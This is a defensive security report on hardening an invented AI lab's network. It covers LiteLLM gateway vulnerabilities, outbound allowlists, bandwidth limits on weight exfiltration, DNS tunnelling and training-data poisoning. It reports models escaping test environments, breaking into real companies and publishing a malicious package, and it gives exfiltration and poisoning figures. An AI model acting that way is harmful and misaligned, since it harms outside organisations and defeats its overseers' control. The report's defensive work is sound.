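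LiteLLM's maintainers published a notice of the flaw on their project page on 20 April 2026. GitHub's global advisory database, which feeds many automatic warning tools, listed it on 24 April. Clark reports that the first attack came 36 hours and 7 minutes after that listing, or about 5 days and 7 hours after the first notice. The attacker went straight for the tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and the gateway's settings. Clark describes only an attempt to access the tables and saw nobody use a stolen key, though SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* presents the attempt as successful.

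Other flaws followed, including two that attackers exploited (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Entries in OSV, a public database of flaws, describe a way around the login (OSV, *LiteLLM*, 2026) and a missing permission check (OSV, 2026). In October, LiteLLM announced a flaw in its licensed edition (LiteLLM, 2026).

| What the flaw allowed | What an attacker needed | Fixed in version | Source |
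|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the gateway's database | A connection | 1.83.7 | Clark |
| Running commands through the tool-testing function | An account, or a second flaw that bypassed the login | 1.83.7 | eSecurity Planet, Microsoft |
| Using connected tools with a made-up key | A connection | 1.84.0 | eSecurity Planet |
| Reaching management functions without a login | A connection, and no server in front that checks host names | 1.84.0 | OSV |
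| Changing settings and taking over the gateway | Any account | 1.83.0 | OSV |
| Redirecting the gateway's requests to capture provider keys | Any account | 1.83.9 | Palmer |
| Becoming an administrator in the licensed edition | A connection | 1.103.10 | LiteLLM |

Suppose the invented site installs updates at the same time each week. The chance of an update falling within the 36 hours before the April attack is 36/168, or 21%. If the staff had followed the maintainers' own notices and the patched version was already available, the chance would have been 127/168, or 76%.

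Even 76% may now be too optimistic. LiteLLM says it has to assume that attacks begin when it releases a fix, even before it publishes a notice, because anyone can have an AI model compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. That assumption is reasonable, since Wiz's researchers found flaws in LiteLLM with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

In October, LiteLLM responded by giving the fix privately to customers with a licence, the only ones affected, before making it public. It finished the fix on 6 October and published it on the 27th, a week later than planned, because it struggled to make sure that every customer knew of the fix and had installed it. LiteLLM plans to keep sharing fixes privately first for the most severe flaws, but it hasn't decided how to include people who use the free version.

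Waiting for an official listing can be slower still. OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) describes a flaw, rated at the maximum severity of 10, that let anyone read files on the gateway without logging in. LiteLLM released fixed versions on 27 October, and the flaw's public record is dated 6 December, 40 days later. OffSeq knows of no attacks that used the flaw, but an operator who updated only after such a listing would have run a vulnerable gateway for those 40 days.

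Operators can't count on installing a fix before the first attack, so they need to limit who can reach the gateway before anyone knows of a flaw.

### Deciding what the internet can reach

Management functions should have a private interface that only administrators can reach. If the gateway software offers everything on one port, the operator can put a simpler server, called a front proxy, in front of it to forward only the kinds of request on an approved list. The proxy can then refuse requests to change settings, test tools or issue keys. If the proxy also checks host names, it blocks the login bypass that OSV describes, even on a gateway without the fix.

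A front proxy of this kind wouldn't have stopped the April attack, which arrived as an ordinary chat request. For operators who couldn't update at once, Clark suggests having the proxy reject keys that contain quotation marks or database commands, though this works only against a known flaw. For lasting protection, Clark recommends keeping the gateway on an internal network or behind a proxy where client and server both prove their identity, usually with certificates. Operators can require certificates from business customers but hardly from the general public, so those running a public service have to accept more risk or keep less on the gateway.

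Running public and administrative functions on separate hosts makes the second option possible. The invented site could use 2 of its 4 gateway servers for customers, 1 for staff, and 1 for administration and the gateways' databases. The site answers customers with its own model, so the customer servers don't need keys for outside providers. Only the staff server would hold those keys, and nobody could reach it from the internet.

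This change removes 44 pairs from the site's table of connections: 8 because the fourth server no longer needs to reach the 8 inference servers, and 36 because the 12 workstations need to reach only one gateway server instead of four. It adds 3 pairs because the other three servers need to reach the databases, so the total falls from 1,076 to 1,035. An intruder on a customer server could directly reach 9 hosts instead of 8, but this small increase in exposure is justified because it keeps the provider keys off that server.

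Neither measure protects much against people who already have an account. Check Point, the security company that reported two of the flaws in the table, found that any account holder could take over a vulnerable gateway. Palmer repeats Check Point's advice to delete unused accounts and to test whether limited roles actually restrict what users can do. The only workaround OSV lists for the missing permission check is to restrict who receives keys.

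### Keys and secrets

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how someone at the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to one of its internal systems on 27 May 2026. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, but they never revoked the key. On 10 October, an intruder used it and found a GitHub token with the owner's rights over all the company's code. This led to a tampered release of LiteLLM.

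A key valid for a week would have been useless by early June. A token limited to the repositories the system worked on would have given the intruder much less access. Staff also need a way to confirm that they have revoked an exposed key, for example by trying to use it.

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, instead of sharing the master key. If a key at the invented site expired after 7 days and allowed $50 a day, a thief could spend at most $350. If the key never expired, the thief could spend up to $6,800 over 136 days. By default, LiteLLM accepts a virtual key from any address, so a thief can use it from anywhere that can reach the gateway.

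The gateway's spending limits apply only to virtual keys. Someone who steals a key issued by a provider can send requests directly to that provider, so the operator also needs a spending cap on its account with that provider.

Many operators pass secrets to a program in environment variables, settings the program receives when it starts. The intruders in the LiteLLM and Kestra cases searched these variables. Microsoft instead advises using a managed secret store, a separate service that gives each program only the secrets it has permission to use. A store keeps keys out of container settings and makes them easier to replace.

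But the gateway still has to hold a key in memory to use it, and eSecurity Planet reports that attackers on Wiz's decoys tried to get the master key from the running program. The store also has to recognise the gateway, often by its machine's cloud identity. Shriki found that a user with sufficient rights could make LiteLLM forward requests to any address, and so obtain the machine's cloud credentials. LiteLLM's developers don't consider this a flaw and haven't changed it. The gateway's cloud identity should therefore give access only to the secrets the gateway needs.

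### The gateway's database

Microsoft also recommends a private connection for the database and strict firewall rules, so that only the gateway can reach it. A stolen database password then can't be used from any other machine. These measures don't protect against an intruder on the gateway, or against a flaw like the one in April, where the attacker's query ran through the gateway's own connection.

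The gateway's read access to the database matters more in those cases. The invented site could keep the customers' virtual keys in one database and the staff's keys and provider keys in another, with a different password for each. An attacker who used the April flaw on a customer server would then get the customers' keys but not the provider keys.

The gateway should refuse requests when its database is unavailable, even though this interrupts the service. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes a LiteLLM setting that admitted requests during an outage. Version 1.82.3 gave those requests an administrator's identity and treated any error from its database software as an outage. With the setting on, an attacker who could cause a database error might become an administrator.

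### Limits on request size and rate

An attacker can also try to overload the gateway (denial of service), and a faulty program can overload it by accident. Counting requests gives only partial protection because some requests need far more computation than others. The invented site answers about 23 requests a second, producing about 11,600 tokens. A customer who asked for one 50,000-token answer every second would add only 4% to the number of requests, but would be asking for more than four times the site's normal output of tokens.

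The gateway therefore needs to limit, for each key, the length of questions and answers, the number of simultaneous requests and the tokens per minute. The front proxy can enforce the limit on question length with little computation, by rejecting requests that are too large before they reach the gateway. At 4 bytes per token, a limit of 100 kB would allow questions of about 25,000 tokens, enough for a long document.

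Per-key rate limits take effect only after the gateway has checked the key. The April attack targeted that check, which Clark notes had no rate limit in LiteLLM. The front proxy should therefore have its own limits, on requests from each source address and on the total number of failed logins. Per-address limits alone are easy to evade. The April attacker switched to a second address after 21 minutes, and Clark suspects the use of a tool that changes addresses to avoid such limits.

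Spending limits can help someone disrupt the service, because a thief who uses up a team's budget with a stolen key also locks the team out. A warning at half the budget would give staff time to replace the key.

If a flood of traffic fills the 10 Gbit/s internet link, the internet provider or a specialised filtering service has to discard the packets before they reach the link. No setting on the site's own machines helps, because the traffic has already filled the link by the time it reaches them.

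### Whether one gateway is too great a risk

A central gateway puts many secrets in one place. Microsoft recommends treating it as "Tier-0", the level the Foundation for American Innovation gives the management network. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how three flaws, combined, let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway. It also shows that an intruder could go beyond stealing secrets and insert commands into the answers the gateway passes to AI agents such as Claude Code. An intruder on one gateway might therefore take over agents on many workstations.

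Intruders can still steal provider keys if each team keeps its own instead of using a gateway. RAGFlow stored its own keys, and intruders stole them. Suppose each of the 12 workstations at the invented site held one provider key and had a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. Thieves would get at least one key in about 22% of years. A single gateway with the same chance of a break-in would lose all 12 keys at once, but in only 2% of years. The average loss would be 0.24 keys a year in both cases.

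The choice depends mainly on whether the operator can protect a gateway better than an average workstation. That is doubtful if the gateway's management functions are open to the internet, but much more likely if only staff can reach the gateway, because administrators have one machine to update and one place to revoke keys.

A gateway also shows who is using which model and how much they are spending. Without one, the operator would have to work this out from the providers' bills, and might not know about every account. Clark warns that teams often set up their own gateways without a security review, so an operator that decides against a central gateway may end up with several it doesn't know about. Separate gateways for customers and staff limit the damage from a break-in, and the operator can still see all the traffic if both send their logs to the same place.

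## Restricting outbound connections

An outbound allowlist would have stopped the intruders at the LiteLLM gateway from sending out stolen keys and fetching more software. Outbound rules matter as much as inbound ones because many attacks need an outbound connection, however the intruder got in. Intruders have to send stolen data out, and their programs usually have to contact a controller for orders, since the firewall would block a connection in the other direction. An AI agent, a model that acts by running programs and using tools, can harm outsiders only if it can reach them. This risk exists even without a break-in, and several agents caused such harm in 2026.

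### Refusing by default

The safest outbound policy blocks every new connection except those explicitly allowed. Containers need particular care because, as Hammouchi and Lenzini point out, they have unrestricted outbound access by default, and the host's ordinary firewall settings don't limit it.

Their decoy is a small working example of how to block it. The decoy has to answer strangers without ever contacting anyone else. All its programs run under one unprivileged user account, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles that account's packets in three ways:

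1. It allows connections to 127.0.0.1, so the programs on the machine can still communicate with each other.
2. It allows packets that belong to a connection a visitor opened, so replies get out.
3. It drops the first packet of any other connection.

Restricting outbound connections takes two one-line firewall rules, one for IPv4 and one for IPv6, which stay in force after a restart. The restriction also applies to any new service, because it runs under the same account. A bug in the decoy's programs can't lift the restriction, because the kernel enforces it.

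An inference server could use nearly the same rules, with exceptions for the storage servers. But an intruder with administrator rights could delete the rules. They also cover only one account, so a program could pass its data to another service on the same machine that is allowed outbound connections. The firewall at the edge of the site should therefore block the same connections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

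The invented site has a short list of exceptions. In the table, two of the gateway servers are for customers, one is for staff, and one is for administration and databases.

| Hosts | What they need from outside | Outbound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 customer gateway servers | Nothing, they only reply | Refuse all new connections |
| 1 staff gateway server | Outside model providers | Proxy, listed providers only |
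| 1 gateway server for administration and databases | Nothing | Refuse all new connections |
| 8 inference, 24 training and 8 storage servers | Nothing | Refuse all new connections |
| 1 management server | Software and datasets | Proxy, listed sources only |
| 3 other management servers | Nothing | Refuse all new connections |
| 12 workstations | Web and email | Proxy, longer list |

Only 14 of the 60 hosts need to open outbound connections, and 12 of those are workstations. Other sites may need more exceptions, such as one for a data transfer node.

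### A proxy with an allowlist

An outbound proxy is a server that opens external connections for other machines. To reach a model provider, the staff gateway server requests a connection to the provider's domain name from the proxy. The proxy checks whether that server may contact that name, looks up the address, opens the connection and records how much data passes. The edge firewall accepts new outbound connections only from the proxy, so it blocks any program that tries to connect directly.

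A proxy can filter outbound connections by domain name, which works better than filtering by IP address. Large providers change their addresses often, and one address may serve thousands of unrelated customers.

Even a list of allowed domain names restricts only where data goes, not whose account receives it. If the list includes a cloud storage service, an intruder can upload stolen files to their own account there. The same applies to a model provider, which accepts long texts from anyone with a key. One remedy is for the proxy to add the site's own key to each request and reject requests that already contain one. The proxy then has to handle the requests unencrypted, so it is as sensitive as the gateway and needs the same protection.

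Many services that staff use for downloads also accept uploads. In one of the test incidents described below, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software comes from. An allowlist that included PyPI so that servers could install software would also have allowed that upload.

### Internal software mirrors

A software mirror is an internal server with copies of the packages, container images and models that the site uses. The other servers install from the mirror, so they don't need a connection to public registries. If the mirror blocks uploads, nobody can use it to publish anything. Staff still have to check what goes into the mirror, since all the other servers will trust it.

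Staff can fill a mirror in advance, for example every night from an approved list, or the mirror can act as a caching proxy and fetch each package when a server first requests it. Caching is more convenient, but it gives every server behind the proxy an indirect connection to the internet, and a flaw in the caching software might make that connection direct. After agents escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments in July 2026, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that their access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary".

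A mirror filled in advance is the better choice for the training servers at the invented site. An engineer who needs a new package may have to wait until the next day, but training jobs normally use a fixed set of packages. The management server in the table could fetch the packages, and the proxy could limit that server to the registries on the list.

### Controlled name lookups

A machine that can't open any outside connections may still be able to send data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into addresses. The machine asks a server at the site, called a resolver, to look up a name, and the resolver passes the request to a server run by the domain's owner. An intruder who owns a domain can therefore receive stolen data by putting it in the names that the machine looks up. The program on the LiteLLM gateway contacted its controllers partly this way.

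A domain name can have at most 253 characters. If each lookup carries 150 bytes of stolen data, sending the invented site's 400 GB of weights would take about 2.7 billion lookups, or 31 days at 1,000 a second. Rate limits on lookups therefore help prevent theft of the weights, but they are almost useless against theft of a provider key, which fits into one lookup.

The stronger control is a DNS resolver that answers queries only for the site's internal names and never forwards any. The 46 hosts that need nothing from outside can use it, and so can the servers behind the proxy, because the proxy does their outside lookups. A resolver that forwards some queries and blocks others is much harder to get right, as OpenAI found in September 2026.

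### Cloud metadata addresses

Machines rented from a cloud provider can get credentials from a metadata service, usually at the address 169.254.169.254. Any program on the machine may be able to request them. The cloud provider answers the request close to the machine, so it never reaches a firewall at the edge of the site. The operator has to block the address on the machine itself or through the cloud provider's settings.

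The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured shows why the block should apply to the address. The program assembled the address while running, so a scanner searching its code for "169.254.169.254" would have found nothing. It could use both the older version of Amazon's metadata service and the newer one, which requires an extra token. With the machine's identity, it would have searched secret stores at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others. Blocking the metadata address would have kept it from getting that identity, but not from reading keys already on the machine.

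Container services on the same clouds use other addresses for the same purpose, so a rule that blocks only one address leaves the others reachable. A rule that refuses connections by default, such as the decoy's kernel rule, blocks them all without listing any. If a program such as a gateway that reads from a secret store needs cloud credentials, the operator can make an exception for the account that runs it.

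### Limits on volume

The outbound rules described so far don't restrict responses to customers, because the gateway has to send them. An intruder who controls the gateway and an inference server could therefore send out the model weights as responses to an accomplice's requests. Allowlists can't prevent this, but limiting the volume of outbound data can slow it down, because the weights are far larger than the normal traffic.

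Suppose that the operator of the invented site limits outbound traffic on the 10 Gbit/s link to an average of 1 Mbit/s. This allows 10.8 GB a day, enough for the 4 GB of normal answers. The number of days a theft takes is

*T* = *W* / (*B* − *A*)

where *W* is the size of the stolen data, *B* is the daily limit and *A* is the part of it that normal answers use.

| Stolen data | Limit | Normal answers | Time needed |
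|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB | None | Ignored | 320 seconds |
| 400 GB | 10.8 GB a day | None | 37 days |
| 400 GB | 10.8 GB a day | 4 GB a day | 59 days |
| 100 GB | 10.8 GB a day | None | 9 days |
| 100 GB | 10.8 GB a day | 4 GB a day | 15 days |

The 100 GB rows are for a thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, for example by storing each 16-bit number in 4 bits. The copy would probably perform slightly worse, but most thieves would accept that. The longer times are more realistic for a thief who wants to stay hidden, because using the whole limit would leave nothing for customers, and their complaints would probably expose the theft on the first day.

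Lowering the limit slows theft more than proportionally, because an attacker can use only the gap between the limit and normal use. A limit of 5 GB a day would leave only 1 GB spare, so stealing the full weights would take 400 days. But the site would run out of capacity on any day with 25% more requests than usual.

The operator could enforce the same average as the daily budget by slowing the link to 1 Mbit/s, but this would delay answers during bursts of traffic. The site's answers average 0.37 Mbit/s. In an hour with four times that traffic, they would need 1.48 Mbit/s, and about 108,000 of them would still be waiting at the end of the hour. With a daily budget, the same hour would use 0.67 GB, about 6% of the day's allowance, without delaying any answers.

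With a budget but no speed limit, a thief could send out the unused 6.8 GB in less than six seconds. Adding a loose speed limit of, say, 5 Mbit/s stretches this to about three hours and still leaves room for busy periods. The budget should also cover a rolling 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, a thief could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

The figure of 4 GB covers only the text. Many services send answers one token at a time, and each token may travel in its own message with a few hundred bytes of labels. With 200 bytes of labels per token, the day's answers would grow from 4 GB to 204 GB. A limit high enough for that would let a thief copy out the full weights in about two days, even using only the 200 GB a day allowed for labels. Sending 50 tokens per message would cut the total to about 8 GB, which fits within the budget. An operator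 should therefore measure the real outbound traffic before choosing a limit, and may be able to reduce it first.

Volume limits work poorly for some kinds of site. If the invented site answered with images of 1 MB each, it would send 2 TB a day, five times the size of the weights. Sites that train one model together constantly exchange weights or gradients, and offsite backups can be just as large. Training and backup traffic needs its own link to a fixed partner, so that the limit on the internet link can stay low. All routes to the internet also have to share a single limit, because three routes with 10.8 GB a day each would be enough to send out the weights in 12 or 13 days.

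Even a good limit only delays theft, and someone still has to notice it before it finishes. The first ShadowRay campaign went unreported for about three times as long as the 59 days in the table. A limit also doesn't protect small secrets such as keys and passwords, because sending them uses almost none of the data allowance.

### What developers have published about limits

When Anthropic announced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth in the environments that hold its weights, reasoning that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. It gave no figures, and no developer seems to have published any since, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from a real developer would take, although they can for the invented site.

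The idea fits the advice in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report describes 38 ways of attacking weights and five levels of security, the highest of them meant to withstand the most capable states. Among other things, it recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, which leaves fewer outbound routes to limit, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the weights.

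Developers have since made broader commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, finds that 11 developers' policies cover security for model weights. OpenAI lists outbound controls among its basic protections, alongside access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring. It had also proposed, according to The Decoder, that AI systems should be able to run offline, isolated from untrusted networks. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how well outbound controls worked in practice than these statements of intent.

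### Test machines connected to the internet by mistake

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. In a common type of test, the model has to attack a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The practice network should be closed, since the model has instructions to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment, the machines had live internet access, although the model was told that they had none. The companies didn't notice the open connection until late July, when Anthropic began searching its records after a disclosure by OpenAI. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January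 2026, which it disclosed in September.

One model copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published the package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

An outbound rule that allowed only the connection to the model would have blocked all of these connections. The scan alone would have produced about 9,000 log entries. Anthropic judges that the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended. It doesn't treat the network as the only cause, because the models also disregarded evidence that their targets were real.

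The test machines were separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data. This separation protected Anthropic, but only outbound rules could have protected the companies outside. Anthropic's policy of blocking outbound traffic by default in its clusters didn't help, because the tests ran in another company's environment. An operator who hires outside testers has to ask about their outbound rules as well.

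Watching for harm would have been a slow way to find the mistake. In its first search, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone observing 500 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing one. Trying once to open an outside web page from a test machine would have revealed the open connection before the first run.

Anthropic now asks its partners for such a check before every evaluation. By default, the test environment may connect only to the interface of the model under test, and the keys for that interface stay outside the environment. Anthropic also wants the instructions to tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. This is a sensible extra precaution, but instructions can't block network connections.

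In a related incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Checking for mistaken connections would not have caught this, because the connection was intentional, but an allowlist of the systems in the exercise might have.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has also disclosed a case in which a model accessed a real organisation during a test. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. At least three developers were affected within a few months, so one contractor's mistake can't be the whole explanation.

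### OpenAI's two escapes and the pause

OpenAI's incidents were a different kind of network failure, because its environments were meant to be closed and had barriers. On 21 July 2026, the company disclosed that models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a test environment. The models then reached the systems of the hosting service Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company had changed by August. OpenAI first stopped its research clusters from running leading models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The new design must prevent an intruder or model that takes over a single job or supporting service from reaching the internet. OpenAI also removed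 shared services that might be vulnerable.

That design rule is useful for any site. To apply it, an engineer asks of each machine and service whether it could open an outside connection if an attacker controlled it. At the invented site, the training servers pass this test as long as the edge firewall blocks their traffic no matter how the servers are configured. The proxy fails because its purpose is to open outside connections. A second, separately managed firewall beyond the proxy, with its own list of allowed destinations, would limit what a compromised proxy could reach.

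On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces this to a gap in the filtering of name lookups. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI set out to improve its test security again because the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

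OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, then removed live internet access from the training of those models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the change on 23 October, the day OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. That account describes the replacement as an "offline world". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented closed environments as one of several layers, alongside work on the models' behaviour, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

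| Failure | What was open | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to July | Test machines had an unintended internet connection | Only the model's interface is reachable, with a check before every evaluation |
| OpenAI, July | A software flaw gave a way out of a closed environment | One compromised job or service must not be enough to reach the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Name-lookup filtering had a gap | Frontier training has no live internet access |

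OpenAI's final step follows from the earlier failures. A capable model can repeatedly test each filtered connection to the internet, and the operator has to get every filter right. Having no live connection leaves fewer filters to get wrong, although a closed environment still depends on the software and hardware that enclose it.

Anthropic took a similar step in October, when it cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. It did so because Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions in tests and internal use, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Network rules alone couldn't address this, because an allowlist doesn't stop an agent from misusing a site on the list. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep access cut until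 it can guarantee control of its agents.

### The cost to work that needs the web

Closing these connections is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of its jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. Other security work contributed to those costs and delays, so they overstate the effect of outbound rules alone. They also came from rebuilding a large research operation in a few weeks, and a site that starts with closed servers avoids most of that work.

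Tests may become less realistic without the internet, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that loss of realism against the risk. Removing access can also make agents behave worse if the task depends on it. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish. Staff who disconnect a test therefore have to confirm that the model can still solve it.

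Some work, such as training a model to search the web or answering questions about today's news, requires outside information. The operator can choose how much of the web to provide.

| Method | What the work loses | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy of web pages | New pages, live search, anything behind a login | Nothing through the web |
| Fetching service that only retrieves pages | Forms and uploads | Data hidden in the addresses requested |
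| Live access to listed sites | The rest of the web | Anything the listed sites accept |
| Open web access | Nothing | Anything |

A saved copy of web pages is practical for much training. A million pages of 100 kB each take up 100 GB, a quarter of the size of the invented site's weights. Every run uses the same pages, so results are easier to compare. The copy goes out of date, so it is better suited to research on how to search than to a service for customers.

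A fetching service gives access to current pages, but each address it requests can carry data out of the site. If it accepted addresses of 2,000 characters at 100 requests a second, about 17 GB a day could leave, which is more than the volume budget. Limiting it to addresses of 200 characters and one request a second would reduce this to 17 MB a day, and sending out the weights would then take about 63 years. A stolen password would still fit in one address. Retrieving a page can also trigger an action on a badly designed website, so the service could harm outsiders.

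The invented site could put agents that need the web on a separate server with no weights, provider keys or customer data. The agents' programs would run there, and the server would reach the model only through the staff gateway. An intruder or misbehaving agent there would have little to steal but could still attack outsiders through the server's web access, so the operator should give the server the narrowest access in the table that lets the agents do their work.

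## Checking where incoming data, models and software come from

At the invented site, a single management server fetches software and datasets, and only from listed sources. A listed source can still send something harmful. An attacker can edit a public web page, take over a software maintainer's account or upload a model under a familiar name, and the harmful content then arrives over a permitted connection. Operators therefore have to check provenance, the record of where data, models and software came from and who has changed them.

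Staff can take days to check training data, model files and software packages. The web pages, documents and tool results that a model reads while answering a user need different precautions, because the user can't wait that long.

### How the checks work

A **checksum**, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 256-bit code for a file of any size. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

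1. The publisher computes the checksum of the original file and publishes it.
2. The operator downloads the file and computes its checksum again.
3. If the codes differ, the operator rejects the file.

An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its checksum, so the operator should get the checksum from a separate source.

**Digital signatures.** The publisher keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. A signing program combines the file's checksum with the private key to make a signature. The operator's program uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the file. The operator should get the public key in advance and keep it, for the same reason as with checksums.

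**Signed model files.** A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and sometimes the code that loads them. If the publisher signed only the weights, an attacker could replace the code without invalidating the signature. The signature should therefore cover a list of every file's checksum.

**Lineage records.** Each entry in a lineage record lists who changed an item, how they changed it, and the item's checksum before and after. If each new entry also includes the previous entry's checksum, it is hard to rewrite the history unnoticed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five other agencies from four countries, recommends a signed database that accepts only additions. Someone who crops an image would add the new version instead of overwriting the old one. The training program should check the database's certificate before each run and stop if the check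 fails.

**Content credentials** are signed statements attached to a picture, video or sound file, usually in the format of the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file, adds the file's checksum and signs the result. A viewer's program can then check the signature and whether the file still matches the checksum.

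| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the code | Whether the publisher's file was good |
| Digital signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact file | Whether the file is harmless, or the key stolen |
| Signed model files | All the files belong to the same release | Whether the model has hidden behaviour |
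| Lineage record | Nobody has rewritten the recorded history | Whether the entries were true and complete |
| Content credentials | Who signed the account of the file's origin and edits | Whether the picture shows what it seems to show |

A photograph of a staged scene can have valid credentials. Missing credentials don't show that a photograph is forged, because many cameras never add them and many websites remove them when a user uploads a file.

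### How attackers get into public training data

Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Attackers often want to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers have described at least three ways to poison public data without breaking into any systems.

**Buying expired domains.** Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put different pictures at the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning. They found that buying $1,000 worth of domains would have let them replace 1,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. When they swapped the images in their own copy and trained a model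 on it, the model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. The NSA puts the cost of poisoning one dataset as low as $60. Including a checksum for each image in the list stops this attack if users verify the checksums.

Developers usually train on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Pages are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a false passage shortly before a page is copied. Editors may remove the passage within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although limits on editing and bans would make the real share smaller.

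A checksum cannot detect a false passage that was already in the original. Allowing time for editors to correct it works better. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied later corrections, editors would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% in five minutes. An operator can get a similar delay by using only passages that appear in two consecutive snapshots, so that a false edit would have to survive for more than a week to be included.

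**Posting comments.** Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would end up in training data. They inserted comments into saved web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and ran the pages through the usual filters. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

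0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. The real number of attempts may be higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments. Advertisements didn't work for poisoning the data because their content didn't appear in the extracted text.

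Crawled web pages have no trusted original to compare them with. NSA suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 poisoned documents to the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. This planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of documents needed hardly depended on the model's size, even though 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

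These numbers make filtering difficult. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would raise the number an attacker needs from 250 to 25,000, which would be a lot to write by hand but easy to generate with a program.

The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour, and more dangerous ones seem to need far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to work as agents on a command line. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that certain file paths require a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. When these documents made up 0.1% of the training text (about 500,000 documents), a model with 4 billion weights produced the command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. It fell to 1.4% with only 2,500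 poisoned documents, in a single training run.

Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an operator who tests only a model's general ability would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

It's unclear whether larger models are safer from poisoning. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over another, and found that later training removed more of this preference in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one 11 times larger kept less than 15%. The type of poisoning probably matters more than model size alone, so later training can't be relied on to remove it.

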